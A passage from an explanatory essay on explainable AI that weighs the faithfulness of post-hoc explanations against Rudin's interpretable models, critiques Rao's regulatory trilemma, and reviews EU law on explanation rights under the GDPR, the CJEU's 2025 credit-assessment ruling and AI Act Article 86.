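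Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP often fall short of these standards, and cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination. But Funke and colleagues tested Zorro by randomly replacing everything an explanation leaves out, which comes close to the relaxed version.

The comparison with physics is weakest in what the audience knows. Physicists know when gases stop behaving ideally, but a rejected applicant looking at a bar chart of LIME weights does not know where the linear formula stops being accurate. Sullivan therefore counts an explanation as a failure if it misleads its users, even when it passes the technical tests.

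### Replacing the model

Rudin would avoid these problems by using models that need no separate explanation, at least for high-stakes decisions. One example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. Its model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
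- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list made errors at about the same rates as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long questionnaire is also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one.

COMPAS is an awkward example for an argument about complexity, though. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if it weren't secret. The comparison is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from a secret formula. It is weaker evidence about whether a simple model can replace a complicated machine-learned one.

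Other work tries to explain why simple models so often do well. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that are about equally accurate on the same data. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this set must contain a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) outlines the reasoning. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, then a large enough region of accurate complicated models must include a simple one. As a rule of thumb, it also suggests trying several very different algorithms, because if they all perform about equally well, a simple model may too.

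Noise in the data may partly explain why simple models often match complicated ones in criminal justice, healthcare and lending, where similar people can have very different outcomes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier data, combined with the way analysts usually train models, make a larger share of models about equally accurate.

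An equally accurate simple model does not explain the complicated one, because two yes/no models that are each right 70% of the time can disagree on up to 60% of cases. A bank that adopts the simple model can explain its future decisions with it, but not the decisions its old model made.

Recent comparisons give Rudin mixed support. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. The EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained neural network. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

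On the other side, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark on which TabPFN-2.5, another pretrained network, substantially outperformed tuned tree-based models. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable that beat standard interpretable models on nearly every data set tested. This result counts against the idea that standard simple models are good enough, but it fits Rudin's broader hope that better interpretable models are possible.

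A model can also count as interpretable and still be hard to understand. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and surfaces an EBM learns are often too irregular for anyone to interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative adds up 15 components, each a single smooth hill or dip over at most two features. The table compares the models on two data sets:

| Model | Bike rentals: prediction error (lower is better) | Diabetes: ranking score (higher is better) |
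|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM, single features only | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Koike's 15 components | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs of features | 49.4 | 0.831 |

For diabetes, the simplest model loses almost no accuracy. For bike rentals, its error is nearly three times that of the EBM with pairs, and the error of Koike's model is about a third higher than that EBM's.

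Rudin's case is strongest for noisy tabular data with meaningful features. A readable model has a further advantage there, because any oversimplification that matters lowers its accuracy, which tests can measure. A surrogate's oversimplifications distort the reader's understanding of the original model, which is much harder to detect. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large lead in computer vision but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such networks. For large language models, nobody has found a short list of rules that can perform the same tasks.

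Rudin also proposes two laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organizations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The second seems easier to enforce, because failing to find a good interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists. Rudin acknowledges that searching for one can take a lot of expertise and computing time.

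### Explaining less or guaranteeing more

When no simple replacement is adequate, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness. They suggest explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations are always incomplete. This advice is sensible, but their inequality covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't show how accurate a partial explanation can be.

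Someone also has to decide what an explanation must get right. A bank may be satisfied with a rule that is right for 99.9% of applicants, but the remaining applicants may object. Rao's purpose-specific requirement would at least make the choice explicit, because a regulator would state which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable, what form the explanation may take and how complex it may be. For example, a bank might have to provide a decision tree with at most 15 questions that matches its model for 99% of applicants for small loans.

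Günther and colleagues would instead add information about how stable or simple the model is. The refused applicant in the earlier example couldn't be sure that paying off $6,000 would work as well as paying off $5,000. If the bank added to its local explanation a guarantee that lower debt never counts against anyone anywhere in the model, the applicant could be sure, provided nothing else changed.

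Rudin counts such guarantees among the milder forms of interpretability, so the two proposals overlap. A model too large to read can still behave predictably in the way that matters to the applicant.

Someone has to verify the guarantee, however, and the bank has an interest in looking good. Günther and colleagues cite findings that local explanations are hard to audit afterwards, and that developers can build models whose explanations always look harmless. If the bank builds the guarantee into the model's design, an auditor has something more definite to check.

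### The regulatory trilemma

Rao's Theorem 4.6 states that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure both what a model can do and what a person can understand. A law that sets no limit on capability must allow models far more complex than any explanation a person could follow. By the complexity gap theorem, every understandable surrogate for such a model is wrong on at least one input. Rao then says the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows.

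This last step fails. The bound Rao cites is on the largest error for any single input, and it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The average error can shrink as the gap grows. In the earlier example with the random password, going from 100 yes/no features to 200 doubles the gap to about 200 bits, but the short rule is wrong on one input in 10⁶⁰ instead of one in 10³⁰.

Complexity is also a poor measure of capability. A random table of decisions is extremely complex but useless, while a short program can multiply large numbers faster than any person.

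A weaker version of the theorem is true. No regulator can allow every possible model and also guarantee a short, accurate surrogate for each, because allowing every model means allowing random tables. A person can take in about 7,000 bits in five minutes. By the earlier counting argument, any explanation of that length is wrong on more than 45% of possible inputs for nearly every yes/no model with 20 features. But banks and hospitals don't want random tables, and the result doesn't prevent a regulator from approving a capable model that has a good short explanation.

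Rao writes that regulators can respond by limiting the complexity of models, accepting some error in explanations, or no longer requiring that people can understand the explanations. The Burden of Proof recommends that developers document which of these compromises they have made and how large each one is. This advice is useful even without the theorem, because any of the three may be necessary for a particular model.

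Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Rao also suggests that this article may contain a contradiction. But it doesn't require explanations to be correct on every possible input, so the theorem is no reason to think the requirement is impossible to meet.

### What EU law requires

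The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin complained that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company in this position must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't concise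 and intelligible. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the explanation also has to cover any gap between the company's actual assessment and the result it reported to the customer.

This standard is compatible with the mathematical limits because it doesn't require an account of the model's output on every input. A short, true statement about one decision can satisfy it. For the loan model, "we approved you because your income is high and your debt is low" would probably be enough for an applicant approved on those grounds alone. A surrogate that imitates the outputs using different features would be much harder to defend, even with high fidelity, because it doesn't describe what the company did.

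The standard may still be hard to meet for a large network, where the shortest true account of a decision could involve hundreds of features. The court also wants people to be able to challenge decisions, and Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that local explanations of existing models are not enough for this. Telling a customer that one different set of data would have changed the result is helpful, but without a guarantee, it only shows what would happen in that one case.

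Someone other than the customer could also check the explanation. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, the CJEU requires it to give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority with access to the model could compare the explanation with what the model does.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". The words "main elements" leave room for a short explanation that omits details. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

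Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). It is less clear whether the amendment also delays the right to an explanation in Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system.
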